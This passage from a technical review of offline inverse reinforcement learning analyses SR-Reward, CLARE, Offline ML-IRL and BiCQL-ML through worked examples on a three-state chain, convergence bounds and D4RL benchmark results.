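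One experiment used Relocate, a task in which a robotic hand carries a ball to a target. It added increasing amounts of noise to expert trajectories and totalled the learned reward along each one. The reward trained with negative samples dropped at a noise level of 0.1 and then fell much more steeply. The reward trained without them gave clean and noisy trajectories similar totals until the noise became substantial. This confirms that the fourth loss works as intended, but the test used the same kind of noise as the training. A real mistake, such as closing the hand just before it reaches the ball, may look quite different from random jitter.

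Policy performance is stronger evidence. Azad and colleagues compared versions of the method on three simulated robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill2 benchmark: picking up a cube, stacking one cube on another, and turning a tap. Negative sampling improved results on all three, with larger gains on the harder tasks. The exponential decay also did better than VINS's linear decay, especially at stacking.

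Some of that gain may come from the policy's training data rather than from a better reward. The algorithm also adds the noisy pairs, with their lowered rewards, to that data. They provide examples of what to avoid, which a dataset of pure expert behaviour lacks.

On the stacking task, Azad and colleagues tried a grid of values for $\beta$ and $\sigma$, and performance fell when either was large. They suggest that strong noise produces samples too far from the data to be useful, and that a wide decay gives the expert's pairs and the noisy ones nearly the same reward. Their main ManiSkill2 experiments used $\beta=0.03$ and $\sigma=0.3$, a $\sigma$-to-$\beta$ ratio of ten, which is outside the range they recommend.

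### Does the norm count the expert's visits?

The occupancy measure does follow from the successor representation. If $p(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, Azad and colleagues show that the expert's discounted visits to state $s'$ are

$$\rho(s')=\sum_s p(s)\,M(s,s').$$

This is a weighted average down a column of the successor table, whereas the reward is the norm of a row. *Predecessor Features* (Bailey and Mattar, 2022) describes rows as looking forward from a state and columns as looking backward. The row for a state lists where the expert goes next, not how often the expert arrives at that state.

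Azad and colleagues give no small worked example, but the difference is easy to calculate for the three-state chain. With one feature per state and the action omitted for now, row A of the expert's table is (1, 0.9, 8.1), and its norm is $\sqrt{1+0.81+65.61}=8.21$. The table below also includes a version of the task in which the episode ends after one step in C, which changes row A to (1, 0.9, 0.81).

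| State | Visits if the expert stays in C | Norm if the expert stays in C | Visits if the episode ends at C | Norm if the episode ends at C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 8.21 | 1 | 1.57 |
| B | 0.9 | 9.06 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| C | 8.1 | 10 | 0.81 | 1 |

If the expert stays in C, then B earns more than A despite having fewer visits. A rarely visited state can also earn as much as a common one. Suppose that in one run out of a thousand the expert passes through a fourth state, D, and then goes straight to C. The row for D contains a 1 for D and a 9 for C, so its norm is 9.06, the same as for B, which the expert passes through on nearly every run.

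The norm here measures how concentrated the expert's future visits are. Every row adds up to 10 because the expert is always in some state. With that total fixed, the L2 norm is largest when all the visits are to one state, and it would be $10/\sqrt k$ if they were spread evenly over $k$ states. C scores highest because an expert in C stays there. Concentration can still be a good reward. In tasks where the expert reaches a goal and stays there, the score rises on the way. On the chain, the exact norms also favour the correct action from B, since going left and then following the expert gives a norm of 7.57, compared with 9.06 for going right.

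If the episode ends at the goal, both the norms and the visits fall along the route. The rows no longer have equal totals, since a state near the end has little future left to count, and a learner can earn more reward by delaying. Going left from B and then following the expert has a norm of 2.15, compared with 1.35 for going right. From A, the direct route to C earns a discounted total of 3.59. A learner that presses left forever in A earns ten times the reward for left, so staying put earns more unless negative sampling pushes that reward below 0.36, or 23% of the reward for going right from A. GAIL's always-positive reward created the same incentive. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed adding a separate state for the end of the episode, which should help here too. The pseudocode for SR-Reward has no special case for the last step of a demonstration, so which column of norms applies depends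 on the implementation.

Many locomotion tasks fall between these cases. A running robot repeats the same cycle of movements, so the expert's successor vectors are probably similar from one moment to the next. The reward would then be nearly constant on the demonstrations and lower around them, much like the fixed similarity scores that other methods use. One could test how much the successor vector contributes by replacing the norm with a constant 1 on the expert's data and keeping the decay.

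Switching from rows to columns would fix the count in a small table, but not in a neural network that works with features. Yu, Burgess and colleagues (2023) point out in *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* that successor features have no equivalent of a column. They had to define a separate quantity, predecessor features, which adds up what came before a state instead of what follows it.

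### What Machado and colleagues proved

Machado and colleagues report that the norm reflects visit counts only while the agent is still learning the successor representation. They start every estimate at zero. Each TD update then works as if the agent had received a reward of 1 at each step, so a state's total rises towards its final value and is still low after only a few visits. In state C, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.5, the total is 0.5 after one update, 4.0 after ten and 9.9 after a hundred.

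TD estimates are hard to analyse partway through training, so the proof concerns a simplified version, the substochastic successor representation. It estimates transition probabilities from counts but adds one imaginary visit to each state:

$$\tilde P(s'\mid s)=\frac{n(s,s')}{n(s)+1}.$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of recorded visits to $s$, and $n(s,s')$ is how many of them led to $s'$. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the shortfall shrinks with every visit. For the row total, which is the L1 norm, the theorem gives

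$$1+\frac{\gamma\,n(s)}{n(s)+1}\ \le\ \|\tilde\Psi(s)\|_1\ \le\ 1+\frac{\gamma\,n(s)}{n(s)+1}+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

These limits are very loose for common discount factors. With $\gamma=0.9$, they place the norm between 1 and 9.1 for a state with no visits, and between 1.89 and 9.99 for a state with 99 visits. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the theorem alone is not enough to infer a visit count from a norm. The experiments on RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem with six states, are more persuasive, because the norm for each state grew with the number of visits, at a rate between those of two simple reference formulas.

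Machado and colleagues used the *inverse* of the norm as a bonus, which draws an agent towards states it has rarely seen. Average return on RiverSwim rose from about 25,000 to 1.2 million. They wanted the effect to be temporary. Once learning converges, the L1 norm is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every state, so the bonus is the same everywhere and doesn't change the best policy.

Their theorem does not cover the L2 norm, which they compared with the L1 norm only by experiment. The two norms gave similar results as exploration bonuses, but the agents in those tests were also still learning. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later found that the L2 norm of a related representation that accounts for rewards also works as an exploration bonus. It repeats the condition that the SR's norm encodes counts "while it is being learned".

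Yu and colleagues tested what happens without that condition. Their agents explored grid worlds with no external reward, using a successor table that was either still being learned or fixed in advance. With the fixed table, a bonus based on row norms became much less effective, while one that included column sums remained almost as effective.

SR-Reward's setting is closer to the fixed table. Its dataset never grows, and training draws 128 million examples from it over a million steps with batches of 128. Pairs that appear often in the demonstrations get more updates early on, so the norm may reflect their frequency at first, but that effect should fade as training continues. Azad and colleagues cite the result without its condition.

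### Motor commands inside the norm

SR-Reward appends the raw action to the features, so the successor vector also contains discounted sums of the motor commands. These sums affect the reward in ways unrelated to how often the expert does something. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a command held at 1 has a discounted sum of 10, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 has a sum of 0.53 because the terms mostly cancel. Steady pushing therefore gets a much higher norm than rocking back and forth, even if the expert does both equally often.

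The state features cannot always outweigh this. Their discounted totals add up to 10, and if that is spread evenly over 128 features, they contribute a norm of only 0.88. Expressing a force in different units would also change the reward without changing the behaviour. Rescaling the commands would fix the problem with units but not the cancellation.

### A ceiling below the correct answer

The loss that penalises rewards above 1 conflicts with the Bellman loss. Since the state features are never negative and always add up to 1, their discounted totals over a long run add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For 128 features, the L2 norm is smallest when they share this total equally. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is then

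$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{128}}\approx 8.8,$$

and adding the actions can only increase it. The correct successor vector therefore always breaks the limit in such a run, and the network has to compromise. The list of main hyperparameters that Azad and colleagues provide does not include the discount factor, and 0.99 is merely the customary choice, but the conflict arises for any value above about 0.91.

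On the chain, where $\gamma=0.9$, we can calculate the compromise by weighting the two losses equally and leaving out the others. The norms for A, B and C change from 8.21, 9.06 and 10 to 1.33, 1.46 and 1.82. If the episode ends at C, they change from 1.57, 1.35 and 1 to 1.23, 1.17 and 1. The order of the states stays the same in both cases, so on this example the penalty does little harm to the ranking, but it also does not correct the wrong ranking.

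It does make the reward more short-sighted. The norm of 1.82 in C equals what the correct calculation would give with a discount factor of 0.45 instead of 0.9. The policy's TD learning can still account for later rewards, because it uses a separate value function that the penalty does not affect.

### Transitions that never happened

When the algorithm adds a noisy state-action pair to the policy's training data, it also needs a next state. Nobody has tried the noisy action, so the algorithm reuses the next state from the original recording. The learner then trains on the tuple $(\tilde s,\tilde a,\tilde r,s')$, as if the noisy action led to the same state as the expert's action.

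This is nearly true for a small change to a smooth movement, but less plausible when objects touch. Even if a slightly weaker grip would drop a cube, the altered data still show it in the gripper one step later. The learner is trained on a lower reward for that step, but not on the consequences of dropping the cube. The noise is also not always small. On the locomotion tasks, $\beta$ is 1.0, and motor commands in those simulators range from −1 to 1.

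The false transitions can also help. In the version of the chain that ends at C, a learner trained on the real effect of pressing *left* in A could stay there and collect rewards forever. If the noisy copy of the expert's move changes *right* to *left* but still records B as the next state, the data contain two ways of reaching B and no loop, so the learner chooses *right*, which has the higher reward. The policy does well in that case because its data are wrong about the environment, so the benefit would not carry over if someone reused the reward elsewhere.

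### Limits that Azad and colleagues acknowledge

SR-Reward assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and weights every trajectory equally, so a clumsy demonstration shapes the reward as much as a skilled one. Azad and colleagues report some tolerance for mixed data, but suggest weighting demonstrations by quality as a future improvement. They have no theory of whether training converges with this reward or why the L2 norm is a good way to turn the vector into a number, and rely on experiments for both.

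Negative sampling improves the reward only near the expert's data, because that is where the noisy samples are. This limit matters less offline, where the learner uses rewards only for recorded pairs and their noisy copies. An online learner also needs rewards for pairs further away. Azad and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy online for a million steps, using an SR-Reward learned beforehand from demonstrations. Negative sampling helped somewhat, but the policy still did noticeably worse than one trained on the true reward. They attribute the drop to wrong rewards for unfamiliar states and actions that the learner reached while exploring.

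## Does conservatism fix rewards outside the data?

SR-Reward's reward misled an online learner that had moved away from the demonstrations. Yue and colleagues, who developed CLARE, call this reward extrapolation error, meaning that the learned reward is wrong for states and actions the data do not cover. They attribute it to demonstrations that cover only part of the state space and to neural networks flexible enough to fit those demonstrations while taking almost any value elsewhere.

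### How a policy finds the errors

Suppose a reward network on the three-state chain gives the correct reward for every move except going left from B, which is missing from the demonstrations and gets 2 instead of 0. An agent that shuttles between A and B has a true return of 0, but under this network its return is $0.9\times2/(1-0.81)\approx9.5$, which is more than the 8.1 for going to C.

If the data included a step left from B, TD learning could correct a wrong Q-value but not a wrong reward, because the recorded step has no reward label. Even perfect planning with the wrong reward would lead to the shuttle.

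As with Q-values, optimisation makes the problem worse by selecting for errors. If ten unfamiliar actions are equally good and their learned rewards have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the action with the highest learned reward is overrated by 1.5 on average. With a thousand actions, it is overrated by 3.2. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this effect in language models, where a reward model picks the best of $N$ answers. In its tests, the problem was worst at $N=512$. *RENEW* (2026) points out that a policy that plans in a learned model of the environment will likewise find and exploit the transitions the model gets wrong.

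### Pessimism, with and without a reward

Online learners often use optimism, giving uncertain actions high values so that they will try them. Offline learners need the reverse, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the pessimistic alternative as

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\Gamma(s,a),$$

where the penalty $\Gamma$ is large if the data say little about the pair. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) gets a similar effect without estimating uncertainty. In the simplified form given by *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it adds a term to the usual TD loss:

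$$\mathcal L_{\text{TD}}(Q)+\alpha\left(\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right).$$

The distribution $\mu$ proposes a broad range of actions. Training lowers their values and raises those of the recorded actions.

Lowering values can have the same effect as lowering rewards. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that several standard offline methods behave as if every state-action pair missing from the data earned the lowest possible reward. If that reward is −1 on the chain, the shuttle is worth −4.7 and the expert's route is best again. The pessimistic reward is also wrong, since the true reward for going left from B is 0, but this error keeps the agent near the data.

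In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is still changing, so it is less obvious where to apply pessimism. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) applies it in the policy step of an adversarial loop, using COMBO, an offline algorithm that lowers Q-values on data simulated by a learned model and raises them on recorded data. The discriminator still needs samples of the current policy's behaviour, so the method trains a generator to produce them, which requires a second adversarial game inside the first.

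Yue and colleagues tested a simpler combination, using COMBO as the policy optimiser in maximum entropy IRL. It scored between −525 and 114 across 12 datasets, on tasks where experts score in the thousands. This was their own baseline, and better tuning might have helped, but the result suggests that a conservative policy optimiser alone may not be enough.

### CLARE: a reward that falls in simulation

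CLARE uses mixed data. It learns a model of the environment from the demonstrations and the wider pool, and runs the learner in that model instead of the real environment. For the current policy, it adjusts the reward to lower

$$\mathcal L(r)=Z\,\mathbb E_{\text{rollouts}}[r]-\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}[r]-\mathbb E_{\text{all data}}[\beta r]+Z\,\psi(r).$$

Rollouts are simulated runs of the policy. The loss lowers their rewards, raises the expert's rewards, and adjusts the reward of every recorded state-action pair using a weight $\beta(s,a)$. The constant $Z$ is 1 plus the average weight, and $\psi$ penalises large rewards. If every $\beta$ is zero, the method is ordinary maximum entropy IRL inside a learned model.

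Training alternates between the reward and the policy.

1. Train seven networks to predict the next state, and keep the best five. Each predicts a normal distribution, and the largest predicted spread serves as the uncertainty of a state-action pair.
2. Set the weights $\beta$ by comparing each pair's uncertainty with a threshold $u$.
3. Improve the policy on simulated runs of five steps that start from recorded states. An extra cloning term keeps the policy close to the data.
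4. Take five small gradient steps on the reward loss, and return to step 3.

To see what the loss does, assume that the penalty is the average squared reward over equal numbers of recorded and simulated pairs, and that each reward step runs until it converges. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r=\frac{\text{target share}-\text{rollout share}}{\text{data share}+\text{rollout share}},$$

where the target is the expert's distribution after the adjustment by $\beta$. A pair that appears only in rollouts gets −1. With 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 others, an expert pair with no adjustment that the learner never visits gets 2. If the learner later moves to the unfamiliar pair with a reward of 2 from the shuttle example, the next reward update pushes that value towards −1. The correction reaches only pairs that the simulated learner visits.

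The reward also goes to zero wherever the learner matches the target, much as GAIL's reward becomes constant. CLARE keeps simulated data from earlier rounds, which preserves some contrast between the expert and older, worse policies. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) gives the same reason for training its reward on all past interactions, but it collects new interactions in the real environment.

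### What the weights do

Let $D$ be the number of recorded pairs and $D_E$ the number from the expert. Let $N'$ be the number of recorded pairs with uncertainty at or below $u$, and $N''$ the number of expert pairs above it. CLARE sets

$$\beta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{N''D}{N'D_E} & \text{if the uncertainty is at most } u,\\[2mm] -\dfrac{D}{D_E} & \text{for expert pairs above } u,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{for other pairs above } u.\end{cases}$$

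The negative weight exactly cancels an uncertain expert pair's share of the target, and the positive weight spreads that share evenly over all the well-modelled pairs, whether or not they came from the expert. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 expert pairs are too uncertain, and the well-modelled pairs are the other 4,000 expert pairs and 4,000 random ones. The uncertain pairs lose their 20% of the target, and half of that goes to the random pairs. If there were a million well-modelled pairs, still with only 4,000 from the expert, nearly all of the 20% would go to random pairs.

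A stricter threshold therefore keeps the learner closer to the data but can make it a worse imitator. At the other extreme, if no expert pair exceeds the threshold, every $\beta$ is zero and the pool no longer affects the target.

Yue and colleagues derive the weights from a bound on how far the learner's return $J$ can fall below the expert's. They measure return as a discounted average per step, with true rewards between −1 and 1. For a learned model $\hat T$ of the true transitions $T$,

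$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\text{rollouts}}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(T,\hat T)\big]+2D_{\text{TV}}(\hat\rho^\pi,\tilde\rho^E)+2D_{\text{TV}}(\tilde\rho^E,\rho^E).$$

The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is half the sum of absolute differences between two distributions. The first term is the model's error on the pairs the learner visits in simulation. The second is the mismatch between those visits and the demonstrations. The third is the mismatch between the demonstrations and the expert's full behaviour, which only more demonstrations can reduce.

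Moving a share $m$ of the target from one pair to another can increase the imitation term by up to $2m$, so the move is worthwhile only if the pairs' scaled model errors differ by more than 2. The ideal weights follow this rule, but the resulting target may be impossible for any policy to reach. If the model were inaccurate at B, the rule could remove B from the target and keep C, even though C can only be reached through B. CLARE would then search for the closest match a policy can achieve.

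The bound guarantees little about performance at the discount factor of 0.99 that CLARE uses. Its first term multiplies model error by 198, so an average error of about 1% allows a gap of 2, the largest possible. The theorem also assumes finitely many states. In a continuous simulator without randomness, the distance between a predicted normal distribution and the single true outcome is always 1, however accurate the prediction.

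The true model error is unknown in practice, so CLARE uses the predicted spread instead. But a network can wrongly predict a narrow spread in a region outside its training data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that methods that penalize uncertainty often perform worse when they misjudge it.

### CLARE's results

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Each dataset contained either 10,000 expert transitions, or 5,000 expert transitions and 5,000 from a random or half-trained ("medium") policy. The table gives average returns over seven runs. The data score is the return of the policy named in the first column.

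| Data | Task | Data score | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert and random | Walker2d | 2 | 2,874 | 257 | 18 |
| Expert and random | Half-Cheetah | −505 | 1,114 | 124 | −87 |
| Expert and medium | Walker2d | 3,496 | 3,613 | 1,677 | 1,674 |
| Expert and medium | Half-Cheetah | 4,668 | 4,889 | 2,958 | 2,375 |
| Expert only | Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 2,445 | 1,666 |
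| Expert only | Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 3,751 | 242 |

CLARE beat the other methods on 11 of the 12 datasets, losing only to IQ-Learn on Hopper with expert data. But on Half-Cheetah, it reached less than half the expert's score with 10,000 expert transitions. In a separate test with 50,000 medium transitions, it needed about 50,000 expert transitions to score 10,930.

The random data contributed little. With 5,000 expert transitions alone, CLARE scored 2,858 on Walker2d and 1,714 on Half-Cheetah. Adding random data made almost no difference on Walker2d and lowered the Half-Cheetah score to 1,114. Adding medium data raised the scores on all four tasks, probably because the medium data include some good behaviour.

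Yue and colleagues also chose the threshold $u$ separately for each dataset, taking the value with the highest true score, so someone without the true reward would have to guess it. On Walker2d with random data, a threshold of 0.6 scored 2,990 and one of 0.8 scored 1,083.

### Offline maximum-likelihood IRL

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, leave the expert's distribution alone and put the pessimism in the learner's planning problem. They train a world model $\hat P$ on recorded transitions and add a penalty $U(s,a)$, which is more negative where the model is less certain. For a reward with parameters $\theta$, the learner's policy is

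$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\hat P,\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)+H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy bonus. The outer problem chooses the reward whose policy makes the demonstrations most likely:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Fully optimizing the policy for every reward would be too slow, so the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for 20 simulated episodes and updating the reward by comparing one expert trajectory with one simulated trajectory. This update uses the standard maximum entropy gradient and estimates the learner's term from the simulated trajectory.

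Zeng and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up. The average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds, apart from errors in the Q-function. If the reward is linear in known features, every stationary point is a global optimum of the algorithm's simplified objective.

That objective $\hat L$ differs from the true likelihood $L$ by at most

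$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)|\le\frac{\gamma C_v}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\left[\|P(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\right],$$

where $C_v$ is a bound on the soft values. The average is over pairs the expert visits, so the model may be wrong elsewhere without affecting this bound. With enough transitions from every expert-visited pair, the learned reward is nearly as good as the best one in the class, as measured by the likelihood of the demonstrations.

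This requirement is stricter than it looks. As Kang notes, a soft-optimal expert takes every action with nonzero probability, so "expert-visited" includes every action in every state the expert reaches. The required number of samples is also proportional to $C_v^2/(1-\gamma)^2$. Since values grow roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of samples needed by about 12,000.

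The guarantee also concerns the expert's actions, not the reward. On the chain, suppose the model's training data contain no moves left, and every such move gets a penalty of −5. With a learned reward of zero everywhere, the policy goes left only 0.7% of the time. The penalty alone accounts for almost all of the expert's behavior, so the learned reward can fit the demonstrations without identifying C as the goal. Data on moving left would reduce the penalty, and the reward would then have to account for the expert's choice.

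Zeng and colleagues tested the method with 5,000 expert transitions and larger D4RL pools, and averaged the results over six runs. Cloning used only the expert data, so its score does not depend on the pool.

| Task | Pool | Offline ML-IRL | Cloning | CLARE | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah | Medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Half-Cheetah | Medium and expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 623 | 12,175 |
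| Walker2d | Medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d | Medium and expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 960 | 5,384 |
| Hopper | Medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium and expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,350 | 3,512 |

Expert transitions in the pool helped greatly on Half-Cheetah and Hopper, as the coverage result suggests, but barely on Walker2d. Offline ML-IRL needed few demonstrations when the pool was good. With a single expert trajectory and the medium and expert pool, it scored 10,812 on Half-Cheetah, against 2,799 for cloning.

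CLARE's scores here are far below those Yue and colleagues reported. Zeng and colleagues ran CLARE's official code and attribute the low scores to pools much larger than the demonstrations, which make CLARE imitate the pool. The arithmetic of the weights supports this explanation if many expert pairs exceed the threshold, but CLARE did well on Hopper with the same kind of pool. Tuning may also matter. With 10,000 expert transitions on Half-Cheetah, cloning scored 242 in Yue and colleagues' tests and 4,936 in Zeng and colleagues'. Such a large gap for a simple method makes it risky to compare scores between the two papers.

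### BiCQL-ML: removing the policy and the world model

In *BiCQL-ML*, Park (2025) tries to simplify Offline ML-IRL by using only a reward network and a Q-function. The method alternates between running conservative Q-learning on the current reward and updating the reward. The Q-function implies a policy, $e^{Q-V}$, so there is no separate policy to train.

The natural reward update would increase the log-likelihood of the expert's actions,

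$$\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\left[Q(s,a)-\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}\right].$$

This formula contains the Q-function, which the algorithm holds fixed during the reward update, and does not contain the reward. Its gradient with respect to the reward's parameters is therefore zero. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by working out how the optimal policy would change with the reward. Park instead fits the reward by regression to

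$$Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'),$$

where $V$ is the soft value. Park calls this target a soft advantage, but it is the reward obtained by inverting the soft Bellman equation, as in IQ-Learn.

With exact fitting and no randomness in the transitions, this regression teaches the reward nothing by itself. If ordinary soft Q-learning has solved the Bellman equation for the current reward, then $Q-\gamma V$ is that same reward. All the learning comes from the conservative term, which in Park's version is

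$$\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}-Q(s,a)=-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s).$$

This is the loss for behavioural cloning. In the one-decision example, the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.8. If the conservatism weight is 1 and the rewards start at zero, the difference between the two rewards is 0.75 after one round and 1.08 after two. It approaches $\ln4\approx1.39$, the same difference as in maximum entropy IRL.

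However, the conservative term covers the whole dataset, while the expert data enter only the reward regression. If action 1 makes up 20% of the actions in a pool of equal size, each action appears equally often in the combined data, so the reward difference goes to zero and the expert's preference is lost. Restricting the regression to expert pairs, as Park's pseudocode does, would not restore that preference, because the targets still come from the same Q-function.

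The reward network also never trains on state-action pairs outside the data. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, but the regression does not pass those lower values on to the rewards for the same actions, so the network can still assign them any reward.

### Does BiCQL-ML converge?

Park's convergence proof assumes that each full round is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two candidate rewards closer together. Let $L_Q$ be the most the Q-function can change per unit change in the reward's parameters, and $L_{\text{ML}}$ the most the parameters can change in response to the Q-function. The proof needs $L_Q L_{\text{ML}}<1$, and Park gives the limit

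$$L_Q\le\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L_r$ is the reward's own sensitivity to its parameters. If $L_r=1$ and the Q-function is as sensitive as this limit allows, then $L_{\text{ML}}$ must be below 0.1 for a discount factor of 0.9, below 0.01 for 0.99 and below 0.001 for 0.999.

A simple test shows that the regression does not meet the condition. Add a constant $c$ to every reward in a task that never ends. Every Q-value rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$, and the conservative term stays the same because it depends only on differences between actions. The regression target then rises by

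$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}-\gamma\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma}=c.$$

Two runs whose rewards start a constant $c$ apart therefore stay $c$ apart. The product of the two sensitivities is at least 1 at every discount factor, and no reward network that can add a constant to its output has the unique solution in Park's theorem. The constant does not change which policy is best in an endless task, but if episodes can end, it affects whether prolonging them increases the return.

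The experiments are weak evidence. Park compared BiCQL-ML with behavioral cloning and two adversarial-style imitation methods on four simulated robots, and reports the results only as learning curves. With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on three of the four robots. The comparison leaves out CLARE and Offline ML-IRL, the methods closest to it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and no other researcher's results support it.

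### Missing data and instability are separate problems

The methods differ in what they lower, and in whether the pessimism remains in the reward after training.

| Method | Where the pessimism enters | Does the saved reward contain it? | What training alternates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLARE | Reward on simulated pairs, and weights on recorded ones | Yes, where rollouts went | Reward and policy |
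| Offline ML-IRL | Penalty added while the policy plans | No, the penalty is separate | Reward and policy |
| BiCQL-ML | Q-values of unrecorded actions | Not for those actions | Reward and Q-function |
| SR-Reward | Reward on noisy copies of demonstrations | Yes, near the demonstrations | Nothing that depends on the learner |

Conservatism addresses missing data, but not the instability that decoupling the reward from the learner addresses. CLARE still solves a min-max problem, with the learned model in place of the real environment. Yue and colleagues report that it settled within about ten rounds and an hour of training, but needed a fairly small learning rate for the reward to stay stable. Offline ML-IRL and BiCQL-ML have no discriminator, but each still updates the reward in response to something that the reward has just changed.

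Pessimism can even add an adversary. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its world model to minimise the policy's return while training the policy to maximise it. This protects against a model that overestimates the policy's return, but it brings back the kind of adversarial training that decoupling removes.

Kang describes the penalty in Offline ML-IRL as "orthogonal to the underlying estimator", so other methods could adopt it. One candidate is GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang and colleagues. It fits a Q-function jointly to the expert's choices and to the Bellman equation for one anchor action whose reward is known. A second network estimates the average value of the next state, which removes the bias from random transitions. GLADIUS then computes the reward by subtraction. It needs no world model and never solves a planning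 problem for a candidate reward, though it alternates between its two networks. It recovers rewards only for state-action pairs that the data support, so a conservative penalty would still be useful for other pairs.

### Keeping the uncertainty in view

A low reward for an unfamiliar action does not show whether the action is bad or merely unrecorded. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that, in ordinary offline learning, a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. With a learned reward, the mistake can also affect agents trained later in a changed environment. For example, if someone rewires the chain so that *left* leads to C, a reward that penalises *left* because nobody recorded it will keep a new agent away from the goal.

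Some researchers therefore estimate the whole set of rewards that the data allow. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define such a set for offline data and give a pessimistic algorithm, PIRLO, for estimating it. On the chain, the demonstrations do not show where *left* leads. Some rewards explain the expert's behavior only for certain destinations, and a method that returns a single reward does not show this dependence.

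*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the approach to several demonstrators of different skill. It trains a reward function and a value function together on one objective, without training a policy alongside them. The objective penalises violations of the Bellman conditions. It also penalises reward functions under which a demonstrator does worse than its stated level of skill. If the demonstrators' skill is unknown, the user has to choose those levels, and looser levels allow more reward functions.

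Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and store the uncertainty beside it. *From Curiosity to Caution* freezes a language model's reward model and trains a second network to predict its internal features on typical answers. Prediction error then serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, much as in random expert distillation, and the method picks the answer with the highest

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2,$$

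where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ the internal features and $P$ the prediction. With $\lambda=1$, a familiar answer with a reward of 2 and an error of 0.1 beats an unfamiliar one with a reward of 3 and an error of 1.5. The reward and the penalty remain separate numbers, so someone who later obtains data on unfamiliar answers can retrain the penalty without relearning the reward.

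## Do policies trained on learned rewards match those trained on true rewards?

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training one policy on it and another on the true reward, with the same data and algorithm, and scoring both policies on the true reward. The scores are often close. How strongly this supports the learned reward depends on how well a policy would have done with no useful reward at all.

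### SR-Reward on eight tasks

Azad and colleagues ran this test on eight D4RL tasks. In four, a simulated robot has to run, and in the other four, a robotic hand has to open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen or move a ball. They used expert demonstrations, two offline algorithms (f-DVL and SparseQL) and five random seeds. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches a reference expert.

| Task | Cloning | f-DVL, true reward | f-DVL, learned reward | SparseQL, true reward | SparseQL, learned reward |
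| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 86.3 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 82.3 |
| Hopper | 108.7 | 110.7 | 108.3 | 110.3 | 109.6 |
| Half-Cheetah | 104.9 | 104.7 | 103.8 | 106.2 | 106.0 |
| Walker2d | 71.4 | 84.4 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 74.5 |
| Door | 76.9 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 78.3 | 104.1 |
| Hammer | 114.3 | 90.5 | 111.5 | 71.3 | 117.2 |
| Pen | 105.0 | 109.7 | 97.8 | 108.8 | 105.0 |
| Relocate | 93.2 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 80.7 | 90.9 |
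| Average | 95.1 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 98.7 |

On average, policies trained on the learned reward score close to those trained on the true reward, but so do policies trained by cloning, which uses no reward. On the four running tasks, the learned reward did slightly worse than the true one with both f-DVL and SparseQL. Walker2d is the only one of the four where training on the true reward scored well above cloning. There, the learned reward achieved about half of that gain with f-DVL and a quarter with SparseQL, though standard deviations of up to 15 points make those fractions unreliable.

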